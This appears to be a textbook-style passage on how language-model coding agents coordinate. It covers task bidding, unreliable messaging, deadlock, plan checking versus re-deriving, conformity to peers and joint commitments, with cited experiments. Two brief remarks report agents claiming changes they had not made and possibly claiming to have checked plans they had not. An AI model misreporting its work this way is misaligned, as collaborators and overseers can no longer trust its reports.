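### Asking for bids

A and B already have their tasks. If nobody has taken a job yet, agents can use the Contract Net protocol, which Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed for networks of processors that solve problems together. It has three stages:

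1. **Announce.** An agent with a task to hand out, called the manager, describes it to the others. The announcement states who is eligible and when bids are due.
2. **Bid.** Each agent that receives the announcement decides whether it can do the task and wants to. It may be comparing announcements from several managers. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) add in their lecture slides that a bidder should work out the quality it must deliver and, where relevant, a price.
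3. **Award.** The manager compares the bids and gives the task to the bidder it considers most suitable.

*Applications of the Contract Net Framework* (1980) calls this "mutual selection", because the contractor chooses the task and the manager chooses the contractor. No agent has to be in charge permanently, since any agent can announce tasks and bid on those announced by others.

A bid can be written in the commitment formula as C(contractor, manager, the manager awards the task, the task is done). The contractor has to do the task only if it wins. But an agent that bids for two tasks before hearing about either may win both and have time for only one. To prevent this, a bid can expire after a fixed time, or the agent can state how many tasks it will take in total.

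Contract Net would be a good way to share out the forty pages that call `load_user`. An agent that has just worked on the payment pages could bid for those because it has already read the code. Models can be wrong about their own abilities, so the manager shouldn't just accept an agent's claim to be suitable and could give more weight to how it did on earlier pages. Contract Net only decides who does each job, so someone must first settle what `load_user` returns.

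### Why agreement is never quite certain

Suppose A's new function and B's new page must go live together, because either change alone would break the site. A proposes a time and B accepts, but any message may get lost. A doesn't know whether B received the proposal until B's reply arrives. B doesn't know whether its reply arrived, so it may hesitate to switch. A can confirm the reply, but then A doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived.

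No finite number of messages solves this problem. Among procedures that never let one agent switch alone and that make both switch when every message arrives, take one that needs the fewest messages, and suppose A sends the last one. A gets no reply to it, so A must switch whether or not the message arrives. B must then switch without it too, because the procedure never lets A switch alone. The procedure would therefore work just as well without its last message, which contradicts the assumption that it used the fewest. The only exception is a procedure with no messages, but then B would never learn of the plan.

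The agents lack common knowledge of the plan. Both may know the plan, but each would also have to know that the other knows it, know that the other knows this, and so on without end. Singh, citing earlier work by Mani Chandy and Jayadev Misra, writes that real systems have only common knowledge that did not require communication. A practical example is a rule in every agent's instructions, provided that every agent also knows the others have it.

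Real systems therefore accept some uncertainty. They usually acknowledge messages and resend those that get no reply. If each copy of a message independently has a 1% chance of being lost, three copies will all be lost only once in a million times. But the losses may not be independent, since none of the copies will reach B if it has crashed.

Agents can also limit what each of them has to know. *Tosca* (2017) defines a commitment as aligned if the debtor knows whatever the creditor knows about whether the commitment has been created, its condition has been met, or it has been violated, and the creditor knows when the debtor has delivered or the commitment has expired. Neither agent has to know whether the other is aware of what it knows. For example, when a customer (the creditor) pays into escrow and this activates a merchant's (the debtor's) duty to deliver, the merchant has to hear about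 the payment.

The best solution is for A and B to avoid having to act at the same moment. B can write a page that handles both the error and `None`, or it can wait until `test_missing_user` passes on the main branch. If it waits, B relies on a fact it can check, and the site still works if B's last message gets lost. GenCoord's verified handoff works similarly, although Zhu and colleagues tested it only with reliable messages.

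Within a single harness, messages between agents are rarely lost, but the agents may not read them. An automatic receipt shows only that a message reached B's inbox, and a bare "OK" shows little more. B should repeat the terms that affect its work, such as "I will check for `None` and merge after your test passes". Khatua and colleagues found that when CooperBench agents divided their roles successfully, both agents explicitly confirmed the division.

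### How pairs of language models lose an agreement

Language models often fail to turn a conversation into a shared plan, even when every message arrives. *When Plans Collide* draws on Bratman's work on shared intention to divide joint planning into three stages. The agents first learn what they need to know about each other, form one plan together, and then carry out their parts. In a negotiation game, pairs of models failed at all three stages, although each model could find the best solution alone.

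Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, measured similar failures in detail. In their game, two agents buy resources such as wood and stone from a shared supply. Each has private projects that earn points and require particular mixtures of resources. The agents exchange up to five messages each, then choose their purchases separately. If together they ask for more of a resource than there is, both get nothing. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash agents played 720 games of four rounds. The researchers used only scenarios that each model had solved alone when given all the information.

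Pairs of agents scored much higher when they could exchange messages. In the scenarios with the most conflict, the best joint score was half of what the agents could earn in total if each had the supply to itself. Pairs with messages earned 63.2% of that best score, compared with 18.0% for pairs without messages. When the agents' goals were fully compatible, messages raised the share from 56.8% to 87.2%, though pairs with messages still found the best joint plan in only 70.2% of rounds.

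Some pairs settled on a plan before they had enough information. When an agent proposed what its partner should take, it typically did so in the first message, before either agent had described its projects. In the first round, partners followed about a fifth of these proposals exactly, and two in five of the resulting plans were worse than the best available. Over the whole experiment, Claude accepted 44% of such proposals and GPT-5 mini accepted 21%. An agent that announces first should therefore ask what its partner needs before proposing the partner's share.

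Other pairs kept a mediocre plan because it had worked once. In games that repeated the same scenario, pairs stayed within the supply but could have done better in 339 rounds, and they left their plan unchanged in 29.2% of those rounds. They also asked for equal amounts of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and about half of those fell short of the best result.

Finally, agents abandoned plans they had agreed on. A language model that reviewed the transcripts found this in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of rounds in which the pair exceeded the supply. These rates are approximate because the model's labels agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers. Sometimes the agent that had proposed a division worked out a new one from scratch when it was time to buy, without mentioning its proposal. At other times, it noticed a more profitable option and took it.

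To see how much of this came from missing information, Yao and colleagues showed both agents all the projects in 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini:

| Measure | Private projects | Visible projects |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the best joint score | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds that exceeded the supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Rounds with the best joint plan | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Poor plans repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |
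| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |

With better disclosure, the agents made fewer serious mistakes, but they were no better at finding the best plan and abandoned their agreements about as often as before. Yao and colleagues suggest helping agents keep their commitments, though they did not test any way of doing so. A builder could start by having the harness save the final terms and put them back in each agent's prompt just before it acts.

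### When everyone acts at once

Agreement is hardest when agents must act on shared resources at the same time. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with the Dining Philosophers problem from computer science. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs both of the forks beside it to eat, but can pick up only one at a time. If all five pick up the fork on their left and wait for the other one, they are in a deadlock and nobody can eat. Coding agents can get stuck the same way if A locks `accounts.py` and waits for `login.py` while B does the reverse.

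Without messages, deadlock rates ranged from 25% of games for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose their actions at random deadlocked in only 13% of games, since they didn't all make the same move. When the agents took turns instead, GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama 4 Maverick never deadlocked. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of games and Grok 4.1 in 25%, largely because they kept waiting until time ran out, which the researchers also counted as deadlock.

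The researchers then tried several remedies on Gemini with all five agents acting at once:

| Arrangement | Games in deadlock | Meals per time step |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 90.0% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds | 5.0% | 0.532 |
| No messages, instruction to consider what others will do | 5.0% | 0.585 |
| No messages, instruction to vary when to pick up forks | 0% | 0.275 |
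| No messages, fixed order for picking up forks | 0% | 0.733 |

One round of messages hardly helped, because all the agents sent theirs at the same time and could not respond to a clash before acting. With three rounds, they could read the others' intentions and change their own, but they still did what they had said only 76.2% of the time.

The fixed order worked best. Even-numbered agents picked up the fork on their right first, and odd-numbered agents picked up the one on their left. Some neighbours then reached for the same fork, and the one that missed it held nothing while it waited, which prevented deadlock. The rule took one paragraph in the prompt, while three rounds of messages required four to five times as many model calls as the version without messages.

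The remedies have been tested on only one model, mostly with 20 games each. A remedy with no deadlocks in 20 games could still have a true deadlock rate of up to 16%. But the ordering rule also has a long record in ordinary software, where programs avoid deadlock by acquiring locks in a fixed order. If every coding agent must lock files alphabetically, A and B both start with `accounts.py`. Whichever gets it can go on to `login.py`, while the other waits without holding anything the first needs.

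## Receiving a plan: accept it, check it or work it out again

When A's plan for `load_user` reaches B, B can respond in three ways:

- Accept the plan. B treats it as fixed and writes a login page that checks for `None`.
- Check the plan, then plan around it. B confirms that A can carry out the steps in the stated order and that they lead to the stated result. Researchers call this plan validation. It does not involve looking for other plans.
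- Re-derive the plan. B sets A's answer aside, works out for itself what `load_user` should do about a missing user, and builds the page around its own conclusion.

Here B has to judge whether the plan would work if A followed it. B can't learn from any of these responses whether A will keep its word, which depends on A's incentives and record.

### Why re-deriving can break a sound plan

Re-deriving a plan can leave two agents with different plans even when both reason well, because often several plans are equally good and the agents only need to pick the same one. Suppose that `load_user` could return `None`, return an empty record, raise a clearer error, or return a status code along with the user, and that all four would work equally well. If each agent independently picks one at random, they match with probability 1/4. With *n* equally good plans, the probability is 1/*n*. If they have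 to match on three separate decisions with four options each, it drops to 1/64. A message that names one plan raises it to 1, provided B follows the message.

Copies of one model match more often, but still not reliably. In Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of the 30 agents chose the same branch name, so two agents drawn at random would both have used that name only 35% of the time.

B may also lack information that A has. Perhaps A's developer asked for `None` because a mobile app depends on it. B, which sees only the repository, might reasonably conclude that a clearer error would be better. By following A's plan, B benefits from what A knows, even if A never explains its reasons. If B would choose a different plan, it should ask A for its reasons before assuming that A has made a mistake.

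Re-deriving a plan can, however, show that it would work but is needlessly slow, which validation would miss. And when a question has only one right answer, *n* is 1 and the matching problem disappears. For example, two agents that separately count the records a database change will affect should get the same number, and if they do, it is probably right.

### How errors spread when agents accept

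Suppose ten agents work in a chain, each building on the plan it receives, and each has a 5% chance of introducing an error. If they all accept what they receive, the final result contains an error 40% of the time. A check after each step that catches 80% of new errors would lower this to about 10%.

When agents accept an answer instead of working it out themselves, their agreement is also weaker evidence that the answer is right. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If five agents work independently and all answer yes, the odds that they are right are 1,024 (4⁵) to 1. If one agent works it out and the other four copy it, the odds are 4 to 1.

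Agents can make the same mistake without copying each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces "false consensus" to two causes. Agents with the same base model, training or prompts tend to make correlated errors, and agents that see what the others think tend to move towards the apparent majority. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of the first cause, in which five fraud-detection agents share a base model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the model always misreads, so all five approve the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

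A harness can limit the damage by recording which agent worked out each claim and which agents only repeated it. B can then count the claim once, however many messages contain it.

### Comparing the expected costs

The best response depends on how likely the plan is to be flawed and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the chance that the plan is flawed and *L* the loss if B builds on a flawed plan. Checking the plan takes effort *c* and catches a share *s* of flaws. Working it out again takes effort *r* and leaves a chance *m* that B's answer does not match what A does, which also causes a loss of *L*.

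| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept | *pL* |
| Check | *c* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* |
| Re-derive | *r* + *mL* |

Checking is better than accepting when *p* is above *c*/(*sL*). Re-deriving is better than accepting only when *m* is below *p* − *r*/*L*, so B's answer must be less likely to mismatch than A's plan is to be flawed. If there are two or more equally good plans and B picks one at random, *m* is at least one half, so re-deriving makes sense only if A's plan is more likely to be flawed than sound.

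Suppose, purely for illustration, that building on a flawed plan wastes 100 minutes, checking the plan takes 2 minutes and working it out again takes 15. In the first case, there are two equally good plans, so *m* is 50%, and the check catches 80% of flaws. In the second, there is one right answer, which B finds and gets A to adopt 95% of the time, and the check catches only 20% of flaws.

| Case | Chance of a flaw | Accept | Check | Re-derive |
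|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good plans, strong check | 1% | **1** | 2.2 | 65 |
| | 15% | 15 | **5** | 65 |
| | 30% | 30 | **8** | 65 |
| One right answer, weak check | 1% | **1** | 2.8 | 20 |
| | 15% | 15 | **14** | 20 |
| | 30% | 30 | 26 | **20** |

In the first case, B should accept the plan if the chance of a flaw is below 2.5% and check it otherwise. Working it out again is never worthwhile. In the second case, B should accept the plan if the chance of a flaw is below 10%, check it if the chance is between 10% and 22.5%, and work it out again if the chance is higher.

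Re-deriving does this well in the second case only because A corrects its plan when B points out the error. If A ignored the correction, B's correct answer would be useless whenever A's plan was flawed. The formulas also leave out the time needed to fix a flaw that the check finds. If a fix takes 20 minutes, the first threshold rises from 2.5% to about 3.1%. False alarms would raise it further.

B can respond differently to different parts of one plan. Returning `None` instead of an empty record is a choice between good options, so B should accept it. If A writes that nothing else imports `UserNotFound`, B can check this in seconds by searching the code. If A argues that the new behaviour makes one of the login page's security checks unnecessary, B should work through the argument for itself, because the argument is either right or wrong and a mistake could let strangers log in.

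### Why checking is usually cheaper than planning

Computer scientists have studied the difference between checking and planning in a simple model called STRIPS, named after a planning system from 1971. It describes the world as a list of facts that are each true or false. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. In the "propositional" version, each fact is a fixed statement such as "`load_user` returns `None`". The agents' joint plan could look like this:

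| Step | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| A changes `load_user` | The function raises the error | The function returns `None` and no longer raises the error |
| B writes the check | None | The page checks for `None` |
| B merges the page | The function returns `None`; the page checks for `None` | The page is live |

To validate the plan, a program starts from the current facts. It confirms that the first step's preconditions hold, applies that step's effects, and does the same for each later step. At the end it checks whether the goal, a live page, is true. If B had put the merge first, the program would have stopped at that step, because the function would still have raised the error. The program goes through the plan only once, so its running time is polynomial in the length of the plan and the size of the problem. Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity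 of Plan Verification*, describe this result as obvious.

Finding a plan can take far longer than checking one. With 20 possible actions, there are about ten trillion sequences of ten steps. A good planner can skip most of them, but there is probably no method that is fast on every planning problem. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem, and a PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in that class. Computer scientists generally assume that no polynomial-time method can solve a PSPACE-complete problem.

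The proof has two parts. To show that planning is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE, Bylander translated each step of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, into an action. A program that could quickly decide whether a plan exists could then quickly solve all of those problems. To show that planning is itself in PSPACE, he gave a method that needs little memory. To find out whether a plan of at most *N* steps exists, the method tries every possible halfway state and applies the same test to each half. It only has to store about one state for each halving, or about 20 states for a plan of a million steps. But it takes an enormous amount of time, because it may have to try every state at each halving.

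These results are about the hardest cases, and many planning problems are easy. For example, a planner that has to rearrange stacks of blocks can put every block on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up. Bylander showed that a slightly modified version of this puzzle belongs to a class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. If A's problem is that easy, working out the plan again may take B little more computation than checking it, but B could still arrive at a different plan.

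### Plans that are hard to check

Some plans are too long to check quickly. For example, if 30 facts represent the digits of a binary number and the actions can only add one to it, getting from all zeros to all ones takes more than a billion steps. Validation takes a single pass, but that pass must cover every step, even though the problem fits on one page. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) studied actions with only one precondition and one effect. They found a problem with six facts whose shortest plan has 39 steps.

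Hierarchical plans are hard to check for a different reason. In hierarchical planning, a large task such as "release the login page" is broken down into smaller ones by fixed methods. A valid plan must follow those methods, so the checker has to work out which action belongs to which task, which can be difficult if the tasks overlap and several of them include an action such as "run the tests". *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) proves that this problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. This holds even when the checker already knows that the actions can be executed in the given order, and even when the actions have no preconditions or effects. But if every method puts its subtasks in a fixed order, checking takes polynomial time, because it is equivalent to parsing a sentence with a grammar.

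Ordinary plans can also be hard to check if they leave the order of some steps open, because the checker may have to search for an order that works. Plans with branches and loops, such as "if the test fails, revise the function and try again", are harder still. B's work is much easier if A claims only that its plan works, and not that it is the best one. To confirm that a plan is the shortest possible, B has to rule out every shorter plan, and Lin and colleagues showed that this check is coNP-complete even for plans without a hierarchy.

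Language-model agents rarely describe their actions as precisely as STRIPS requires, so B may have to supply the preconditions and effects itself, and may miss some. If B doesn't know that the password-reset page needs `UserNotFound`, A's plan will pass B's check and still break that page.

### Robots that accept every earlier plan

The clearest example of pure acceptance is prioritised planning in robotics, where robots plan their routes in order of rank. The first robot plans as if it were alone. Each later robot treats the earlier ones as moving obstacles whose positions it knows at every moment. *On Multiple Moving Objects* (Erdmann and Lozano-Pérez, 1987), which introduced the method, states that the whole burden of avoiding a collision falls on the robot with the lower priority.

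This saves a great deal of computation. Five robots in a building with 100 possible positions have 100⁵, or ten billion, joint arrangements, including those in which robots collide. A planner that moves all five at once may have to search many of these. Prioritised planning instead runs five smaller searches, each over 100 positions and a number of time steps. *MultiPush* (2026) still uses the method. Its robots, which resemble small cars and push objects around, record their planned routes in a shared timetable, and robots that plan later work around those routes.

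The disadvantage is that an early robot may choose a route that leaves a later one with no way through. Suppose a corridor has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5, and a bay beside cell 3 with room for one robot. Robot *a* has to go from cell 1 to cell 5, and robot *b* has to go from cell 5 to cell 1. In each time step, a robot can move one cell or wait. The robots can't share a cell or swap places directly, but one can enter a cell as the other leaves it.

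If *a* plans first, it goes straight to cell 5 in four steps. Robot *b* can avoid it only by getting into the bay, which can be entered only through cell 3. But both robots would reach cell 3 after two steps. If *b* stays in cell 4 or 5, *a* will run into it. So *b* has no route. The corridor is symmetrical, so the same thing happens if *b* plans first.

If they plan together, however, they can both reach their goals in six steps:

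| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot *a* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Robot *b* | 5 | 4 | 3 | bay | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Agent *a* only has to wait one step at the start. It had no reason to wait when it planned alone, because it ignored *b*. Checking *a*'s original plan by itself would not have revealed the problem, since the route is executable and reaches *a*'s goal. The conflict appears only when *b* tries to plan around that route. A receiver therefore needs a way to report that it cannot find a plan that fits, and the sender needs to take that report into account.

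When one priority order fails, trying others can help, and *CSDO* (2024) describes a search that can explore all of them. In the corridor, however, both orders fail. *Exploiting Subgraph Structure in Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2011) gives a similar example, in which two robots can swap places only if both move aside. The paper points out that prioritised planning is efficient because it never goes back to change an earlier plan, which is also why it misses such solutions.

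A later robot can fail because an earlier one has parked in its way or drives into it. To prevent both, Čáp, Novák and colleagues (2014), in *Prioritized Planning Algorithms for Trajectory Coordination of Multiple Mobile Robots*, revised the method so that each robot avoids the starting positions of all robots that plan after it. The revised method always succeeds if every robot has a route to its goal that avoids those starting positions and the goals of the robots that planned before it. In the worst case, a robot can wait where it is until the earlier ones have parked and then drive around them. The corridor fails this condition because *a*'s goal is *b*'s starting position. A warehouse can meet it by keeping parking bays off the driving lanes.

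Coding agents can follow a similar rule. If A adds a new function, `find_user`, that returns `None`, and leaves `load_user` as it is, B's existing code keeps working and B can switch to the new function when it is ready. The old function is like B's starting position, so A should remove it only after B has switched.

### Do language models rely on partners they cannot see?

On CooperBench, agents often acted as if the work their partners had announced did not exist. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible. Developers train models to ask for evidence and to resist claims they cannot check, since a user may be trying to mislead them. But CooperBench agents work on separate copies of the code. When one agent reports that it has added a handler at line 50, its partner does not find the handler in its own copy and may conclude that it does not exist.

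This is a hypothesis, and the failures could have other explanations. An agent that distrusts a claim would probably ask for proof or write code that works whether or not the claim is true, so one that carries on as before may instead have lost track of the message. Models can also make good use of information about work they cannot see, as Xia and colleagues showed in their Django experiment.

Distrust would also have been justified sometimes, because some CooperBench agents reported changes they had not made. Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents give their partners something to check, such as the new function's exact signature pasted into the message. An experiment could test their hypothesis by giving every receiver the same message and letting only half see the sender's code. If distrust is the problem, that half should do better even though the code adds no new information.

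Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSim*, looked at what agents believe about one another. They ran four models on four tasks borrowed from research on human teams. In Shape Factory, agents make and trade shapes to fill orders. In DayTrader, they choose between private and shared investments. In Hidden Profile, they pool scattered facts to select a candidate, and in Map Task, one agent describes a route that another has to draw. After every action, each agent answered questions about the situation, what its partners were trying to do, and what it planned to do itself. A program then scored how similar the agents' answers were, with 1 as the highest score:

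| Answers about | Map Task | Shape Factory | Hidden Profile | DayTrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The situation | 0.840 | 0.881 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
| Partners' intentions | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.889 |
| The agent's own plan | 0.764 | 0.868 | 0.889 | 0.902 |

Answers about partners' intentions were the least similar in every task except Map Task. The researchers conclude that agents find it hardest to agree on what their partners intend. But the scores are weak evidence for this, because the agents were describing different partners. In Map Task, the guide describes the follower's intentions and the follower describes the guide's, so their answers should differ even if both are right. Comparing the guide's description of the follower with the follower's own stated plan would be a better test.

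High similarity between agents' answers is not always a good sign either. In DayTrader, answers became more alike as groups grew, but the logs suggest this was because the agents all settled on investing privately. Seeing a partner's work was more clearly useful. When the guide in Map Task could watch the follower draw, three of the four models drew more accurate routes under the standard prompt, and GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.98.

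### Agents that give in to wrong peers

Other experiments suggest that models rely on one another too much. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models on quiz questions. Each model answered alone, then again after reading answers attributed to other models. The table shows how often models switched from a correct answer to the wrong one they had read. MMLU covers general knowledge and GPQA covers difficult science, both with multiple-choice questions. SimpleQA asks for short facts without offering options.

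| What the model read | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers who sound certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers who give a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping when peers disagree. The researchers therefore looked at answers that models had kept when one peer disagreed. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. Knowledge of the subject mattered more than size. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, models gave in much less on those where they were more accurate.

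Telling agents to be more sceptical would also make them reject good corrections. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four small open models with six simulated peers. When all six peers were wrong, Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers, and when all six were right, it corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma 2 9B abandoned 18.4% of its correct answers and corrected 5.0% of its wrong ones. Neither model was good at telling right peers from wrong ones, because Qwen usually followed its peers and Gemma usually kept its own answer.

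Averaged over the four models, unanimous peers had a larger effect when they were wrong than when they were right. Compared with a mixed group, a unanimous wrong group raised the share of correct answers that models abandoned from 15.6% to 62.9%, while a unanimous correct group raised the share of mistakes that models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. This comparison is not entirely fair, since the questions that a model got wrong at first were probably harder. The peers also gave no reasons that could have helped the model understand the right answer.

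Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off when they tried to make models less conformist. The strongest published method, a prompt called Reflection, helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct MMLU answers but made them accept 15.3 points fewer correct answers from peers. Only asking models to reason step by step before answering improved both, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, and it did so only in MMLU subjects where they could work out the answer themselves. On GPQA and SimpleQA it brought the same trade-off. Working through the question can give a model new evidence, while an instruction to be sceptical only changes whom it favours. In the experiments by Qu and colleagues, however, reasoning reduced harmful changes only when all the peers were wrong.

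Who gives an answer can also affect whether a model adopts it. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) had 12 open-weight models answer questions after reading seven wrong answers from peers. Without group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.4% when the prompt put the model and its peers in "Group Blue", and fell to 4.2% when the peers were in "Group Green", although the colours meant nothing. Adding a correct answer from the other group could increase conformity. Averaged over the study's three kinds of label, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time, and 21.4% of the time when a member of the other group answered correctly. Step-by-step reasoning halved conformity without labels, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effects of group membership. A harness could also remove labels unrelated to reliability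 and keep a record of how often each sender's plans have worked.

These results do not fit easily with the idea that models distrust whatever they cannot check. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, models gave in to their peers most often on SimpleQA, where they had little to check an answer against. But in these quizzes the peers' answers were in the prompt when the model decided, while a CooperBench agent had to remember a plan and apply it many steps later in a shared coding task. The same model could easily give in too quickly on a quiz and forget its partner's plan while coding. The conformity experiments also used only open models, many of them small, and none involved plans.

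A builder can test whether an agent accepts plans uncritically or ignores them by sending it a mixture of sound plans and plans with a deliberate flaw. If the agent follows 95% of the sound plans and 95% of the flawed ones, it is accepting whatever it receives. If it follows few of either, it is ignoring its partner. The builder should measure both rates from the finished code, since an agent may write that it has checked a plan when it hasn't.

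## Revising or withdrawing a plan

Suppose B has accepted A's plan to make `load_user` return `None` instead of raising an error, and has half written a login page that checks for `None`. A then discovers that a billing script relies on the error. If A has to stick to its plan, billing will break. If A can restore the error without telling B, B's page will crash, and B will have little reason to plan around A's announcements again. The agents need rules on when a plan may change and who must be told.

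### Joint commitment

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) considers a convoy of two cars. One driver leads, and the other, who doesn't know the way home, follows until they do. Suppose each driver intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. If the leader realises that they don't know the way either, they have to give up, because a rational driver can't pursue a goal they believe to be impossible. The leader could then drive off without telling the follower and still not break the agreement.

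The arrangement is fragile even if this never happens, because both drivers know it could. When the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may assume the follower now recognises the road, and drive on. When the leader makes an odd turn, the follower may decide the leader is lost and make other plans.

Levesque and colleagues' solution is a joint commitment, which two agents have if they meet three conditions:

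1. They mutually believe that they have not yet reached the goal. (Each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on.)
2. They mutually believe that they both want to reach it.
3. Until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, they mutually believe that each of them has it as a "weak goal".

An agent has a weak goal if it is still pursuing the goal, or if it has privately found out that the goal is finished and is trying to make this mutually believed. The third condition has to allow for the second possibility, because if it required both agents to keep pursuing the goal itself, one agent's private discovery would violate it.

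An agent may therefore stop working on a goal it knows is finished, but it remains committed until its partner knows too. The 1990 definition of a weak goal covers goals that an agent finds are achieved or impossible. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) adds goals that have become irrelevant. For example, A would have to tell B if A found that another agent had already changed `load_user`, that the billing script made the change impossible, or that both developers had dropped the login page.

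In return, B can keep working without watching A, because A will tell it if the work becomes pointless. B should carry on even if it suspects that A has given up. This may waste some of B's time while A's message is on its way, but if agents stopped as soon as they had doubts, a single misunderstanding could end the project.

The theory assumes that agents can always reach mutual belief eventually, but this can't be guaranteed when messages can get lost. Levesque and colleagues suggest giving the agreement an expiry date as one way to handle this. A, or the harness if A's session has ended, can then resend the notice until B acknowledges it or the agreement expires.

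### Commitments plus conventions

In *Commitments and conventions*, Jennings (1993) objects that this theory combines commitments with conventions, which a designer should keep separate. A convention is a rule for when an agent should reconsider a commitment and what it must then do. Because the theory builds one convention into its definition of commitment, it can't describe an agent that fanatically pursues a goal it believes to be impossible. If the two are separate, a designer can change the convention without changing the commitment.

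Jennings claims that all coordination mechanisms reduce to commitments and conventions. Commitments make agents predictable enough to plan around, and conventions let them adapt when circumstances change. Jennings supports this by describing three established techniques in these terms: organisational structures, exchanging information about plans, and multi-agent planning. The fixed order for picking up forks in DPBench would also fit, as a commitment that the agents never reconsider. But since a convention may be empty, it is hard to think of a mechanism that would not fit. The claim is therefore more useful as a checklist for designers than as a theory that an experiment could refute.

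One of Jennings's conventions is for agents that can send only a limited number of messages. An agent reconsiders its commitment if it has satisfied it, can no longer satisfy it, or no longer has the reason for which it made it. It then follows four rules:

1. Drop the commitment.
2. If the commitment was satisfied, tell everyone with a related commitment.
3. If it was not, tell everyone whose commitment strongly depends on it.
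4. Also tell those whose commitments weakly depend on it, unless the communication channels are overburdened.

A dependency is strong if the other agent can't succeed without the result, and weak if the result would only help. B's page strongly depends on what `load_user` returns. An agent rewriting `load_order` that hoped to copy A's approach has a weak dependency, because it can work out its own.

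Jennings's basic convention for teams also requires that when one member's commitment changes, the others work out whether the joint commitment is still viable. If B has recorded which parts of its page rely on `None`, it can see at once what A's change affects.

Agents should agree on the convention when they agree on the action. If B asks A only for a new function, A has no duty to tell B when the function is ready or if A abandons the work. A designer can save the agents this negotiation by setting one convention for the whole system.

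### When a notice is worth its cost

Tambe turned the theory of joint commitment into a working system called STEAM. It grew out of work on simulated helicopter pilots for military training. These agents at first coordinated through plans that developers had written for particular situations, and they failed in ways nobody had foreseen. One commander broke off a battle and flew home without the rest of its company. In another exercise, a scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report. Tambe's team tried adding more special cases, but new failures kept appearing.

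STEAM replaces the special cases with 283 general rules. Before starting a team activity, the leader asks the members to commit to it and waits for them to confirm. If a member later finds a reason to end the activity, it must tell the team the reason before acting on it. The designer also specifies whether an activity needs all members to do their parts or only some. If the only scout crashes, the company can now infer that its mission has failed and fly home.

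If agents announced every such discovery, they would send a great many messages. STEAM therefore compares the cost of a message with the harm that it might prevent. Let *u* be the probability that the others do not already know, *M* the cost of the resulting confusion, and *K* the cost of the message. Staying silent costs *uM* on average, so the agent should send the message if

*uM* > *K*.

In good visibility, pilots don't announce that they have passed a waypoint, because the others can probably see this and little depends on it. They do report enemy tanks, even though the others have probably seen them too, because the consequences of missing them are very serious.

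An agent may also be unsure whether its discovery really ends the plan. Let *w* be the probability that it does, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. The agent should announce the end of the plan if

*wuM* > *K* + (1 − *w*)*F*.

Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that the billing script will force it to keep the old error. B can't see A's working copy, so *u* is 1. B would waste 60 minutes if A kept the error without telling it, needs one minute to read a message, and would lose 20 minutes to a false alarm. Announcing a withdrawal would save B 12 minutes on average but lose it 17, so A should announce one only if the chance exceeds about 26%. STEAM also has a milder message that warns of a threat to the plan without ending it. If a warning would halve B's expected loss, it would save six minutes and take one to read, so A should send it immediately.

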